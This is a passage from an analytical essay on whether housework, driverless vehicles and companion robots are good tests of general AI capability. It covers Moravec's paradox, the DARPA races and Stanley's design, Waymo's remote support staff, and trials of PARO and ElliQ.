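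The word "learning" is also ambiguous. A company may train a neural network on thousands of hours of housework, install it in a robot and never update it. Such a robot uses learned skills, but it won't learn that this household keeps its knives in the top drawer. Common sense poses a similar problem. A robot that puts used tissues in the bin and socks in the laundry may understand what people want done with them, or may have seen many examples of tissues and socks. Tests with unannounced chores and unusual objects would help distinguish these possibilities, but good performance on familiar chores would not.

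### Moravec's paradox

A widely repeated observation about AI also strengthens the argument. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. People now often use "Moravec's paradox" for the much broader claim that tasks hard for humans are easy for computers, and tasks easy for humans are hard for computers. *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* distinguishes the two versions and attributes belief in the broad one to the examples that come most easily to mind.

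Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and he believed that the large sensory and motor parts of the human brain encode what human ancestors learned. But abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that it isn't especially difficult and only seems so because people haven't yet mastered it.

Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, argues that a skill's evolutionary age doesn't fully explain why it is hard for machines, because basic communication is also ancient but computers exchange information far faster than people do. He proposes that a skill will be hard to reproduce if it is old and being better at it also gave animals a large advantage in survival and reproduction. Such skills look easy because nearly everyone is good at them. People judge difficulty partly by how far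 the best performers outperform everyone else, and that gap is much wider in mathematics than in picking up a cup.

Erdil also estimates that the human genome contains a few hundred megabytes of information, while recording the strengths of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes. If he is right, the genome is too small to store these skills, so evolution must have improved how brains learn them. He predicted that AI would take over much of mathematics and software engineering before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons. Progress up to late 2026 fits that order.

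The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan denies that the paradox is a law. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he argues that nobody has tested it and that it reflects which problems researchers find interesting. Programmers rarely discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and researchers make little progress on tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Leaving out both groups makes it seem that tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines, and vice versa.

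Narayanan adds that computer vision was a standard example of Moravec's paradox until deep learning suddenly improved it around 2012. The main ideas behind deep learning already existed when Moravec published his book. Anyone who relied on the paradox in 2011 would have been badly wrong about vision, and Narayanan warns that people who rely on it now could be wrong about robotics.

His criticism is convincing against the broad version. It is weaker against Moravec's original comparison, which covered a few specific abilities and described the following decades fairly well. But an accurate record of which problems were solved first doesn't show that the order was inevitable.

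In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), the roboticist Ken Goldberg attributes the lag in robotics to a shortage of data. He writes that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large AI models. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of activity. At that rate, he remarks, a general-purpose robot would take 100,000 years, but the rate could increase. Package-sorting machines from Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years, though on a narrow range of work.

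The roboticist Benjie Holson proposed a "robot Olympics" of everyday tasks, such as using a key, washing a greasy pan and turning a sock inside out. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that the company's existing robot model succeeded 52% of the time on average after further training on each task it attempted, mostly with under nine hours of data. A standard vision-and-language model without the earlier robot training completed none of the tasks, which suggests that broad physical data matters a great deal. But the company ran the tests itself, and because it collected data for each task, the result isn't evidence that the robot could handle a task it hadn't been trained on.

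The evolutionary explanation and the data explanation are compatible. People pick up physical skills so readily that they seldom write them down, and Physical Intelligence notes that nobody posts instructions on how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan. But the two explanations affect housework's value as a milestone differently. If data is the main obstacle, a rich company could build a competent household robot largely by paying for more recordings. If brains learn physical skills by a much better method than current software, a competent robot would more likely require a new learning method, which might be useful for many other things.

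### Whether dexterity and reasoning come apart

The argument also assumes that the abilities needed for good housework would be useful in other tasks. This is most plausible for planning and common sense. A robot that can organise a dinner around a late guest and a broken oven might also be able to plan a delivery route. The ability to hold a wet glass securely is useful for other manual work, such as stocking a bar, but not for desk work such as checking a contract.

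People can reason extremely well without manual dexterity. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had severe cerebral palsy from birth and could control little more than his head and eyes. He typed with a stick strapped to his forehead, and his autobiographical book *Under the Eye of the Clock* won the Whitbread Book of the Year award. A housework test would have measured almost none of his abilities. A monkey can peel fruit neatly but can't learn algebra, so dexterity can also exist without much abstract reasoning.

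Language models are further evidence of the separation. They became fluent and good at answering general questions without handling an object. The roboticist Rodney Brooks acknowledges in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that these models succeeded without the grounding in real-world experience that everyone had expected them to need. Harnad's Total Turing Test relied on the same expectation.

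Some scientists still believe that intelligence depends on having a body. The Queensland Brain Institute explains that brains help animals remember where food is, plan safe routes and prioritize emotionally significant memories, none of which would be much use to an animal that couldn't move. On this view, building robots is the surest way to create a truly intelligent machine. Narayanan also speculates that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine can learn without the older abilities it depends on.

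Those who hold this view also have answers to the examples of Nolan and the language models. Nolan couldn't use his hands, but he could see, hear and feel, and other people took him places. His life shows that understanding doesn't require dexterity, but it leaves open whether understanding requires a body. Language models learned from text written by people with bodies, so they may have acquired the results of physical experience without having any.

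These answers are reasonable, but they undermine the housework argument, because if a machine can get enough understanding from human writing, it can become highly capable without doing housework. The evolutionary history doesn't settle the matter either, since an ability that evolved to guide movement may now work without it. Researchers could test the view by training two similar models, one with extensive robot experience and one without, and comparing them on tasks that involve no physical action. If the model with robot experience did clearly better, that would be good evidence that physical experience improves reasoning in general.

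### Separating the body from its control

Teleoperation helps show whether a robot failed at a chore because of its body or its control software. If a person can steer the same robot through the chore using only its own cameras and other sensors, then its body can do the chore and its sensors provide enough information for a skilled controller, so the problem lies in the software. An operator who stands in the room watching the robot spoils the comparison, because the operator has information that the software lacks.

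Remotely controlled robots were doing chores long before autonomous ones could do them reliably. MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* (2009) describes Readybot, a prototype that could clear a kitchen table, load a dishwasher, and clean and dry surfaces under a person's control. Two years earlier, Kemp and colleagues had written that everyday handling tasks would be too hard for the best robot "bodies and brains" in existence. Readybot suggests that the bodies were good enough for at least a few chores.

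A more recent robot shows how much flexibility the operator can add. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes four-legged robots that assist people with limited mobility. At home, the operator steered the robot to pour a glass of water and plug in a wheelchair. He chose these tasks because he would enjoy having help with them, and neither had been used to develop the system. The robot's hardware could do both, but the operator supplied the ability to take on new tasks.

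The most serious limit of teleoperation as a test is the operator's poor sense of touch. Brooks describes videos from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes seven seconds to pick a match from a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, and today's teleoperation systems convey almost none of that information. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, adds that operators usually can't feel forces at the robot's wrist or do more with its fingers than open and close them. He guesses that operators are precise to within about one to three centimetres. That is precise enough to fold towels but not to thread a needle.

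Delay and fatigue also keep operators from doing everything the hardware would allow. IEEE Spectrum's *The Heaphy Project*, which describes an attempt to let online workers steer a PR2 with a keyboard and mouse, compares the internet lag to driving a car that responds a couple of seconds after the driver turns the wheel. The operator in *Beyond Cybathlon* reported fairly high mental demand, and his times for pouring water varied widely. A person may therefore be able to do a chore once, slowly, but not keep doing it all day. Software running on the robot doesn't get tired and has less delay.

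For these reasons, an operator's success is much more informative than an operator's failure. A failure may be due to the robot's hands, the connection or the controls. Engineers can sometimes identify a physical limit without an operator test. Physical Intelligence could not attempt one of Holson's tasks, hanging up a shirt with its sleeves inside out, because the robot's gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve. The Queensland Brain Institute's claim that physical limitations are not the issue is therefore too sweeping. Its example is Atlas, an agile humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, but an agile robot may still lack suitable hands.

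When a robot completes a chore under a remote operator's control, the result doesn't show what kind of control the robot lacks, because the operator supplies both the decisions and the movements. 1X sells a humanoid called NEO, with a company expert supervising remotely for chores it can't yet do alone. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, much of the remote operator's contribution is higher-level thinking. The paper lists what handling a household's requests involves, such as interpreting what people want, deciding where things belong, putting the steps in order and responding to interruptions.

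Researchers could separate these contributions by dividing the work between a person and a robot. The table gives three versions of this experiment for a chore that the robot has failed to do alone.

| Who chooses the steps | Who controls the movements | What success would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | The hardware is adequate |
| Person | Robot | The robot can make the movements but lacked a good plan or sound judgement |
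| Robot | Person | The robot's plan was good but its movement control was not |

In the last version, the operator has to follow the robot's instructions exactly, even when they are silly. Otherwise the operator will quietly use common sense to fix the plan.

### What passing and failing would each show

A strict test of a household robot would use several randomly chosen homes, unannounced chores and no remote operator. If general capability includes physical work, a robot without it would probably fail this test. But a robot whose control system had general capability might also fail, because of a weak wrist or a gripper that can't feel a glass slipping. Passing is therefore strong evidence of general capability, while failing is weaker evidence against it until someone has ruled out hardware as the cause.

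The likelihood ratio makes the difference easier to see. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Chance of passing with general capability | Chance of passing without it | A pass multiplies the odds by | A failure multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict test, doubtful hardware | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.42 |
| Strict test, hardware shown to be adequate | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
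| Adequate hardware, after training on very many similar homes | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 0.07 |

If it is doubtful that a robot's hardware can do the chores, a pass multiplies the odds of general capability by 12, but a failure only cuts them by a little more than half. If people have already done the chores by teleoperating the same robot, a failure is nearly as informative as a pass. Training on very many similar homes makes a pass weaker evidence, because a robot without general capability is then more likely to pass, but a failure is still strong evidence against general capability.

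Hendrycks and colleagues define general capability as covering only cognitive tasks. Under that definition, a robot's success at housework in unfamiliar homes would still be evidence of planning and common sense, but a robot could fail just because it controls its movements poorly.

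## Vehicles that cross terrain without a driver

Household robots haven't yet passed a test that strict, but driverless vehicles passed one nearly as strict in 2005. The vehicles needed little general capability to reach that celebrated milestone, and people then waited a long time for a useful service.

### Why open ground seemed to need intelligence

A person driving across a desert has to judge whether a dark patch is a shadow or a hole, and whether an object ahead is a rock or a bush that will bend. People make these judgements from long experience of what things are and how they behave. Open ground also varies without limit, so it seemed, as it had with housework, that a machine would have to understand what it saw to cross it.

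In 1979 a wheeled cart that Moravec had programmed at Stanford took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs, because it stopped every metre or so to process its camera images. A car travelling at 35 miles per hour covers a metre in about 0.06 seconds.

### The DARPA races

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, held three races for driverless vehicles. Sebastian Thrun led the Stanford team that won the desert race in 2005, and in *Winning the DARPA Grand Challenge* he called that race the most significant challenge to mobile robotics in more than a decade.

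| Race | Course | Vehicles that started | Vehicles that finished | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | 15 | None; the best covered 7.3 miles | None |
| Grand Challenge, October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5, of which 4 met the ten-hour limit | Stanley (Stanford), 6 h 54 min |
| Urban Challenge, November 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | Boss (Carnegie Mellon and General Motors), 4 h 10 min |

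In the 2005 race, held 19 months after the first, all but one of the 23 vehicles went further than the best vehicle of 2004. Two entries from Carnegie Mellon finished in 7 hours 5 minutes and 7 hours 14 minutes, and a team backed by a Louisiana insurance company finished in 7 hours 30 minutes. The fifth finisher, a large truck called TerraMax, took nearly 13 hours.

The 2005 race was a good test by the standards of Burnell and colleagues. Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues (2006) report in *Stanley* that DARPA kept the route secret until two hours before the start and allowed no manual intervention. DARPA had also announced that an ordinary four-wheel-drive pickup truck could physically drive the whole course. Like a teleoperation test of a household robot, this meant that a failure would most likely be due to the software.

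The rules removed much of the difficulty. Each team received a file of 2,935 map positions marking out a corridor between 3 and 30 metres wide, with a speed limit for each stretch, so no vehicle had to choose its own route to the finish. When one robot caught up with another, officials paused the slower one and the faster one drove round it as if it were a parked car. The main tasks left were to find the road and avoid obstacles at speed.

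The Urban Challenge restored some of this difficulty. On a disused air base in Victorville, California, the robots had to obey traffic rules and choose which way to go while sharing the streets with one another and with cars driven by people. Stanford's entry, Junior, came second in about 4 hours 29 minutes.

### How Stanley drove

Stanley was a diesel Volkswagen Touareg with sensors on its roof and six computers in the boot. Thrun and his team describe about 30 programs running at once, which together did the following:

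1. **Estimating its own position.** A statistical filter combined satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel speeds 100 times a second. If the satellite signal dropped out, the filter could keep the position accurate for up to two minutes, and the car slowed to 10 miles per hour.
2. **Measuring the ground.** Five laser scanners pointed forward and down at different angles. As the car moved, their readings built up a cloud of points in three dimensions, reaching about 22 metres ahead.
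3. **Labelling the ground.** The software divided the ground into a grid. It labelled a cell an obstacle if two nearby points differed in height by more than a set amount, such as 15 centimetres. Cells with readings but no such pair counted as drivable, and cells without readings as unknown.
4. **Looking further ahead.** A camera searched for drivable ground up to about 70 metres away.
5. **Choosing a path.** Ten times a second, the software compared many possible paths, each of which shifted the car left or right by some amount, quickly or slowly. It penalised paths that hit obstacles, left the corridor or strayed from the middle of the road, and picked the best one.
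6. **Choosing a speed.** Separate programs each recommended a speed, based on the speed limits and bends, the steepness and roughness of the ground, and the health of the car's own systems. Stanley drove at the lowest of them.

The labelling step failed badly at first. If the software misjudged the car's tilt by half a degree, flat ground 22 metres away appeared to be about 19 centimetres too high or too low, which is enough to create an obstacle that wasn't there. On a set of test data, the software wrongly labelled 12.6% of drivable ground as obstacles. The team noticed that these errors grew with the time between the two laser readings, so they changed the rule. The software now marked an obstacle only if

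P(true height difference > threshold) > required confidence

and it trusted a height difference less when more time had passed between the readings.

To set the threshold and the other values in this rule, the team had a person drive the car over clear ground. The software labelled the ground under the wheels as drivable and strips on either side as obstacles. These labels were crude, since much of the ground at the sides was also flat, but they took almost no effort to produce. After tuning, the share of drivable ground wrongly labelled as an obstacle fell to 0.002%.

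Stanley also learned during the race. The range of its lasers limited it to about 25 miles per hour, and the team thought it would need to reach 35. The camera software couldn't use a fixed rule to recognise a road, since dust, sunlight and surface all change. Instead, it took a patch of ground 10 to 20 metres ahead that the lasers had already found drivable, located the same patch in the camera image, and recorded its colours. It then looked for connected areas of similar colour further away. When the car moved from tarmac to grass, the software adapted in less than a second.

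Stanley's team did not use the camera to steer, because a change of colour often doesn't mean the ground is undrivable. If the camera found no clear road within 40 metres, the car slowed to 25 miles per hour and relied on its lasers. Thrun and his team estimate that without the camera Stanley would have finished in about 7 hours 5 minutes, possibly behind one of the Carnegie Mellon vehicles.

This system couldn't recognise a bush or a rock. Thrun and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't distinguish tall grass from rocks or drive in traffic. This hardly mattered on a desert road, where obstacles are mostly at the sides and a car that keeps to the middle avoids most of them without detecting them. Like the designers of the dishwasher, the team had found a method that worked without having to deal with most of the variety in the task.

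### From the desert to paid rides

Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 with Thrun in charge and several veterans of the DARPA races on the team. It was soon testing cars on Californian roads with a person behind the wheel. The project became the company Waymo in 2016. Waymo began charging for rides around Phoenix in 2018, mostly with safety drivers on board. In October 2020, fifteen years after Stanley's win, it opened a service there to the general public with nobody in the driver's seat.

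Reliability explains much of the delay. The Stanford team measured the average distance between failures that required a human driver to step in. That distance rose from about 1 mile in December 2004, ten months before the race, to 20 miles in July 2005. The last 418 miles of testing before the qualifying event had no failures.

By the 3/*n* rule, a run of 418 miles without a failure shows only that failures came less often than about once in 140 miles. American drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles. Not every failure would have caused a crash, but a taxi company still needs far more evidence than a racing team does.

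Waymo was operating in 13 American metropolitan areas on 1 September 2026. Its ten largest fleets had more than 3,600 cars in total, including over 1,200 in San Francisco and over 900 in Los Angeles, according to Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026) in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that Waymo was making this expansion within a single week in late October.

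The most reliable ride numbers come from California, where companies report to the state. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, gives 1,528,823 driverless rides for September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger, which hurts profits but is little evidence of how well the software works. In a title, Herger asks whether Waymo provides four million rides a month nationally. That figure looks too high, because by Bloomberg's fleet estimates each car outside California would have to give about twice as many rides as each car in the state.

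### Brooks's criteria and the remote staff

In 2019, before any of this, Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed*, set three criteria for saying that autonomous taxis are on the road:

- No human safety driver is on board.
- Members of the public choose the destination and pay.
- The cars use regular streets, among unrestricted human-driven cars.

He wrote that no trial on public roads met the first condition at the time, and that Waymo's Phoenix trial accepted only 400 approved passengers. Waymo's current service meets all three conditions as he worded them.

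In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks still doesn't consider the cars driverless, and he counts three groups of people who help them. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff give the cars instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers, who find the jobs through an app called Honk, shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks contrasts the cars with his own company's warehouse robots, which run without remote operators. He therefore isn't a disinterested judge, but his description of the staff is specific.

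A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how much Waymo's driverless cars could depend on remote staff. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Waymo then changed the software so that cars would proceed more decisively during a power cut.

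Remote staff advise Waymo's cars but don't steer them, which is very different from teleoperation. Each piece of advice is still an intervention, and Waymo doesn't publish how often staff intervene. Brooks reports a belief that the cars get such help every few miles, but he gives no source.

Brooks also argued that general AI can't arrive before self-driving cars do, because a machine with human-level general intelligence could certainly drive. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project, expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years, so Brooks concluded that general AI was at least that far off. The logic holds if general AI includes physical skills, but the conclusion depends on Urmson's estimate and on what counts as driving. Brooks meant a car that can go anywhere without help, which nobody has built. A more limited service opened to the public the following year. Waymo has also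 outpaced even Brooks's mid-2026 forecast that it would reach ten major cities by the end of that year.

### Mars, mines and pavements

Driverless vehicles were used in some places long before they were used on city streets. Radio signals take between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover there in real time. NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in 2021, used its own hazard avoidance for nearly 90% of the distance it drove in its first Martian year. People chose roughly where it should go, as they did in the desert races.

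The Japanese manufacturer Komatsu put driverless trucks into commercial service at a Chilean copper mine in 2008, three years after Stanley's win. A mine can keep pedestrians off its haul roads and fit transmitters to all other vehicles there. Much of the fifteen-year wait for driverless taxis therefore came from the need to share the road with the public.

Delivery robots carry food along pavements in many cities, slowly enough that a collision seldom does much harm. Brooks counts at least three people involved in every delivery: one who loads the food, the customer who takes it out, and a remote operator who can take over. It is fair to count the operator but hardly fair to count the customer, who would also have to take the food from a human courier. He adds that no robot has convincingly shown that it can carry a delivery the last ten yards, from the vehicle to inside the front door.

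### Robots that run

In AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI researchers, the typical respondent gave an even chance that by about 2028 it would be feasible for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets.

Beijing's half-marathons for humanoid robots are the closest thing to a trial. In April 2025 the winning robot, Tiangong Ultra, ran the 21 kilometres in 2 hours 40 minutes, with several battery changes and engineers jogging beside it. Most of the other robots did not finish. A year later a robot from the phone maker Honor won in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than any person has run the distance. It averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, which is also faster than any person has run 5 kilometres.

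The robots ran on a prepared course, separated from the human runners, so nobody has staged exactly the race described in the survey. Judged on speed alone, though, a robot met the milestone about two years early. The win is very weak evidence of general capability, because it required strong motors, good cooling and excellent balance, and did not show whether the robot could clear a table.

### Why moving is easier than handling

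A robot crossing a room can usually be ten centimetres off its path without anyone noticing, but if its gripper is ten centimetres off when it reaches for a cup, it misses the cup or knocks it over.

Stanley's race shows how much error driving can tolerate. Its normal sideways accuracy was about 30 centimetres. Early in the race its laser data stalled repeatedly, so imaginary obstacles appeared on its map and it swerved around them. Once it drove briefly onto the bank beside the road, and at its worst it was 10.7 metres from the centre of the corridor. It still won, despite losing some time. The margin for error was smaller in a narrow mountain pass near the finish, where Thrun and his team suspect that driving 66 centimetres further left would have been fatal in many places.

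A moving vehicle also has time to correct itself. Stanley set its front wheels using the rule

steering angle = angle of the path relative to the car + arctan(*k* × sideways error / speed)

where *k* controls how strongly the car corrects. For small errors, the distance from the path then shrinks exponentially, in proportion to e^(−*kt*) after *t* seconds. With *k* set to 1 per second, an error of 10 centimetres falls to about 1.4 centimetres in two seconds. A gripper can correct its aim as it approaches a cup, but once a finger has tipped the cup over, the correction comes too late.

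Driving also needs fewer controls. Brooks lists three for a car (steering, engine and brakes), compared with around 80 joints for a humanoid with five-fingered hands. When a car's software can't handle a situation, the car can usually stop, which is often safe even if it annoys other drivers, but a robot that stops halfway through pouring from a kettle will spill the water.

A vehicle can tolerate errors in position more easily than other errors. A car that misjudges what a pedestrian will do can kill someone, and driving in traffic requires many such judgements.

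### How much general capability it took

Five vehicles finished DARPA's desert course in 2005, and none of them could do anything except drive. Before 2004, a reasonable person might have given a machine without general capability a 5% chance of finishing, so a finish would have multiplied the odds that the machine had general capability by up to 20. That estimate was too low because engineers found ways for a vehicle to cross a desert without understanding it, and nobody could see how easy this was until they tried. Estimates of how hard it would be to fake competence at housework may likewise be too high.

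The situations that driverless taxis still can't handle look different. Brooks describes a Waymo car coming down his steep street in San Francisco while a driver unloaded a nine-foot pallet from a FedEx truck. The car tried three times to squeeze past, and Brooks made it back off by walking towards it. He writes that a human driver would have understood what was happening and turned round. The car eventually turned round, and he infers that a remote worker had told it to. A person therefore probably supplied the common-sense knowledge of how deliveries work.

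Some developers now use more general models to try to give driverless cars broad knowledge of the world. In 2024 Waymo described EMMA, a research system built on Google's general-purpose Gemini model, which converts camera images into a path for the car, written as text. Waymo has since said that its cars' software includes a model trained with Gemini's help to interpret rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle. On this view, narrow methods were enough for a desert race and most city driving, but driving anywhere without help will require such knowledge.

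That is plausible, though Waymo opened its public service years before it described either model, and a car that uses a general model can still only drive. The best evidence would be a fall in requests for human help on the same streets after a general model replaced a narrower one. Waymo has the data to check this but hasn't published it.

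## Companion robots and social understanding

A companion robot would have to understand the same few people for years, whereas a driverless car has to predict what a pedestrian will do over the next few seconds. Brooks left companionship out of his eldercare job, and testers should also score it separately from physical help, because a robot may be capable of one without the other. A robot that lifts a man out of bed without noticing that he is crying is useful but shows little social understanding. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls the quest for home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream".

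### What a companion would have to do

Suppose a robot lives with a widow called Ruth. It has to recognise her son by his voice in a dark hallway. It has to remember that her sister died, so that it doesn't suggest phoning her three years later. When Ruth says she is fine, it has to work out whether she is, and whether she wants company. It should hold back a reminder about her tablets while she is on the phone to the hospital, but interrupt her if the kitchen is on fire. If she confides that she has bought her son a surprise present, the robot should keep quiet, but it may have to tell someone if she says she has stopped taking her heart tablets.

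A robot that did all this for years, in many households, would be a milestone. Phones already recognise their owners' faces, so recognising people would not be enough. The robot would also have to remember them, which is difficult. A person speaks roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 58 million in ten years. A language model that can take in 750,000 words at once would hold less than seven weeks of one person's speech. The robot could store the rest cheaply, but it would have to judge what is worth recalling and what is no longer true.

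Sweatman (2026), in *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI*, describes research by Clara Xie, a doctoral student who is asking older people what should happen to the secrets an owner shared with a companion robot once the owner dies. Xie says nobody knows the answers yet.

### PARO, switched on and switched off

PARO is a robotic baby seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. According to *Increasing efficiency and well-being*, it senses touch and sound, moves its head, flippers and tail, and coos. It also has a basic model of emotions, which lets it appear happy, angry or sleepy. It can learn to respond to a name, but it can't hold a conversation.

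Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested PARO, a robotic seal, on 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. They randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. Residents in the first group spent 15 minutes alone with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. Those in the second did the same with a PARO whose robotic features were disabled, and those in the third received only their usual care. Including the disabled seal makes this an unusually good experiment, because any difference between the first two groups must come from the sensors, software and motors.

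The numbers below are effect sizes, meaning the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Moyle and colleagues treat 0.2 as small and 0.6 as medium.

| Outcome after ten weeks | PARO against switched-off PARO | PARO against usual care | Switched-off PARO against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 | Not applicable | Not applicable |
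| Pleasure | No clear difference | 0.20 | No clear difference |
| Less agitation, on video | No clear difference | 0.12 | No clear difference |
| Less agitation, as rated by staff | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The working PARO robot held people's attention better than the toy did. It also increased pleasure and reduced agitation compared with usual care, which the toy did not clearly do, but the direct comparison of robot and toy was inconclusive on both measures. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that PARO's software made it more comforting than the toy.

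A newer trial can't settle the question, because it had no toy group. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement* reports on 85 people with dementia in six group homes, who had either one or three sessions a week for a month. Caregivers' burden fell significantly in the three-session group, but the change in residents' symptoms was not statistically significant.

Pooled trials provide only limited evidence that care robots help. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) reviewed 34 randomised trials with 2,476 participants, ranging from children in hospital to people with dementia. Of the seven outcomes pooled, only neuropsychiatric symptoms, such as anxiety and delusions, improved significantly, with an effect of 0.44. That result came from six trials, and leaving out any one of five of them made it non-significant. An earlier pooled analysis,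 summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found less agitation but no change in quality of life.

The largest effect among those six trials, 1.05, came from Joy for All, a robot pet that doesn't converse. The trials give no sign that benefit rises with a robot's social understanding, though one trial isn't enough to show that simpler robots work better.

### ElliQ at home

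ElliQ, a talking robot made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small table lamp with a screen beside it and can't leave the table. It uses a camera and a microphone to decide when to start a conversation, and it suggests games, exercises or a call to a relative. In AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, one owner says it remembers that her cat is called Una.

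In *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness*, Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues (2024) report a survey of 173 users, 80% of whom agreed that they felt less lonely with the robot. The survey had no control group, and some of the paper's authors worked for the company that makes ElliQ. People who answered had also used ElliQ on more days than people who didn't. ElliQ itself asked the questions, so users had to give their opinion of the robot to the robot. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that randomised trials are still needed.

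New York State has placed 900 ElliQs and more than 40,000 simpler robot pets in homes, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*. State officials claim a 95% reduction in loneliness. They probably mean that 95% of users said they felt less lonely, since Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026) reports that result for a pilot in Washington State. That figure would include users who felt only slightly less lonely, so it doesn't mean that loneliness fell by 95%.

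The complaints reveal more about social understanding than the praise does. Broadbent and colleagues found that some users were surprised or annoyed when ElliQ started talking unprompted, which it does several times a day. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people found this intrusive or patronising. Even a low error rate would be noticeable. A robot that speaks up ten times a day and picks a bad moment 5% of the time will intrude about 180 times a year.

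### Companions that companies withdrew

Jibo, a table-top robot that recognised faces and swivelled toward whoever was speaking, went on sale in 2017 for $899. Its maker ran out of money the following year. In 2019 the robots played their owners a farewell message explaining that the servers they relied on would soon shut down. Moxie, a $799 robot for children, used language models for conversation. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it too was closing, and parents had to explain to their children why the robot might stop talking.

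These failures are weak evidence about what the robots could do, because a company with a capable product can still run out of money. But they limit what anyone has been able to observe. If a robot's servers shut down after two years, nobody can find out whether it would remember a family for ten. ElliQ has been on general sale only since 2022, so even its first customers have had it for only about four years.

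Language models have made companion robots cheaper to build and more fluent, but not good at judging whom they are talking to. In November 2025 the American consumer group U.S. PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had discussed sexual topics and told testers where to find matches. An adult might have a legitimate reason to ask about either subject, but a teddy bear should be designed to respond as if the user is a child.

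### Why attachment is a poor measure

Owners become attached to these machines. Dorothy Perry, aged 97, told CBS News that she loves Buttons, her battery-powered dog. She likes its bark partly because people outside think she has a real dog. When Sony stopped repairing its original Aibo robot dogs, a Japanese temple held funerals for them.

People's attachment to a companion robot does not measure how well it understands them. In a small New Zealand trial listed in *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, residents touched and talked to PARO, a robotic seal, more than they did the dog that lived in their care home. A dog recognises individuals, remembers them and notices when they are upset, and PARO does almost none of this. Residents may have engaged more with PARO because it was new, or because it stayed in their laps.

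An owner's affection for a companion robot is weak evidence that the robot understands them, because people supply much of the relationship themselves, as children do with dolls. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of owners would grow fond of a robot that understood them and 75% would grow fond of one that didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 90/75, so an owner's affection multiplies the odds that the robot understands them by only 1.2.

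A fall in loneliness is also a poor measure of a robot's social understanding. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase randomly assigned 73 older people living alone in and around Tokyo to four weeks with a small talking robot called BOCCO emo or to no robot. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but it was less than half of what the researchers had considered meaningful when planning the trial.

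Human operators, working in shifts around the clock, wrote the robot's replies. Only its reminders, quizzes and other routine messages were automated, so the result is almost no evidence about AI. It does suggest that a plain little robot can hold a comforting conversation if a person supplies the words, though the participants may have felt better simply because someone was answering them.

### RobotValues

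A better measure would examine a robot's decisions. *Robot Values* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) presents a benchmark, RobotValues, in which a model sees a household scene and chooses what a robot should do next. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot could mop the floor for safety or comfort her, and neither choice is simply correct.

The researchers made the scenes in several steps:

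1. Language models wrote household situations based on the backgrounds of real survey respondents in 64 countries.
2. They proposed actions that served different values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety.
3. They wrote how each person affected might react, and used those reactions to label the value behind each action.
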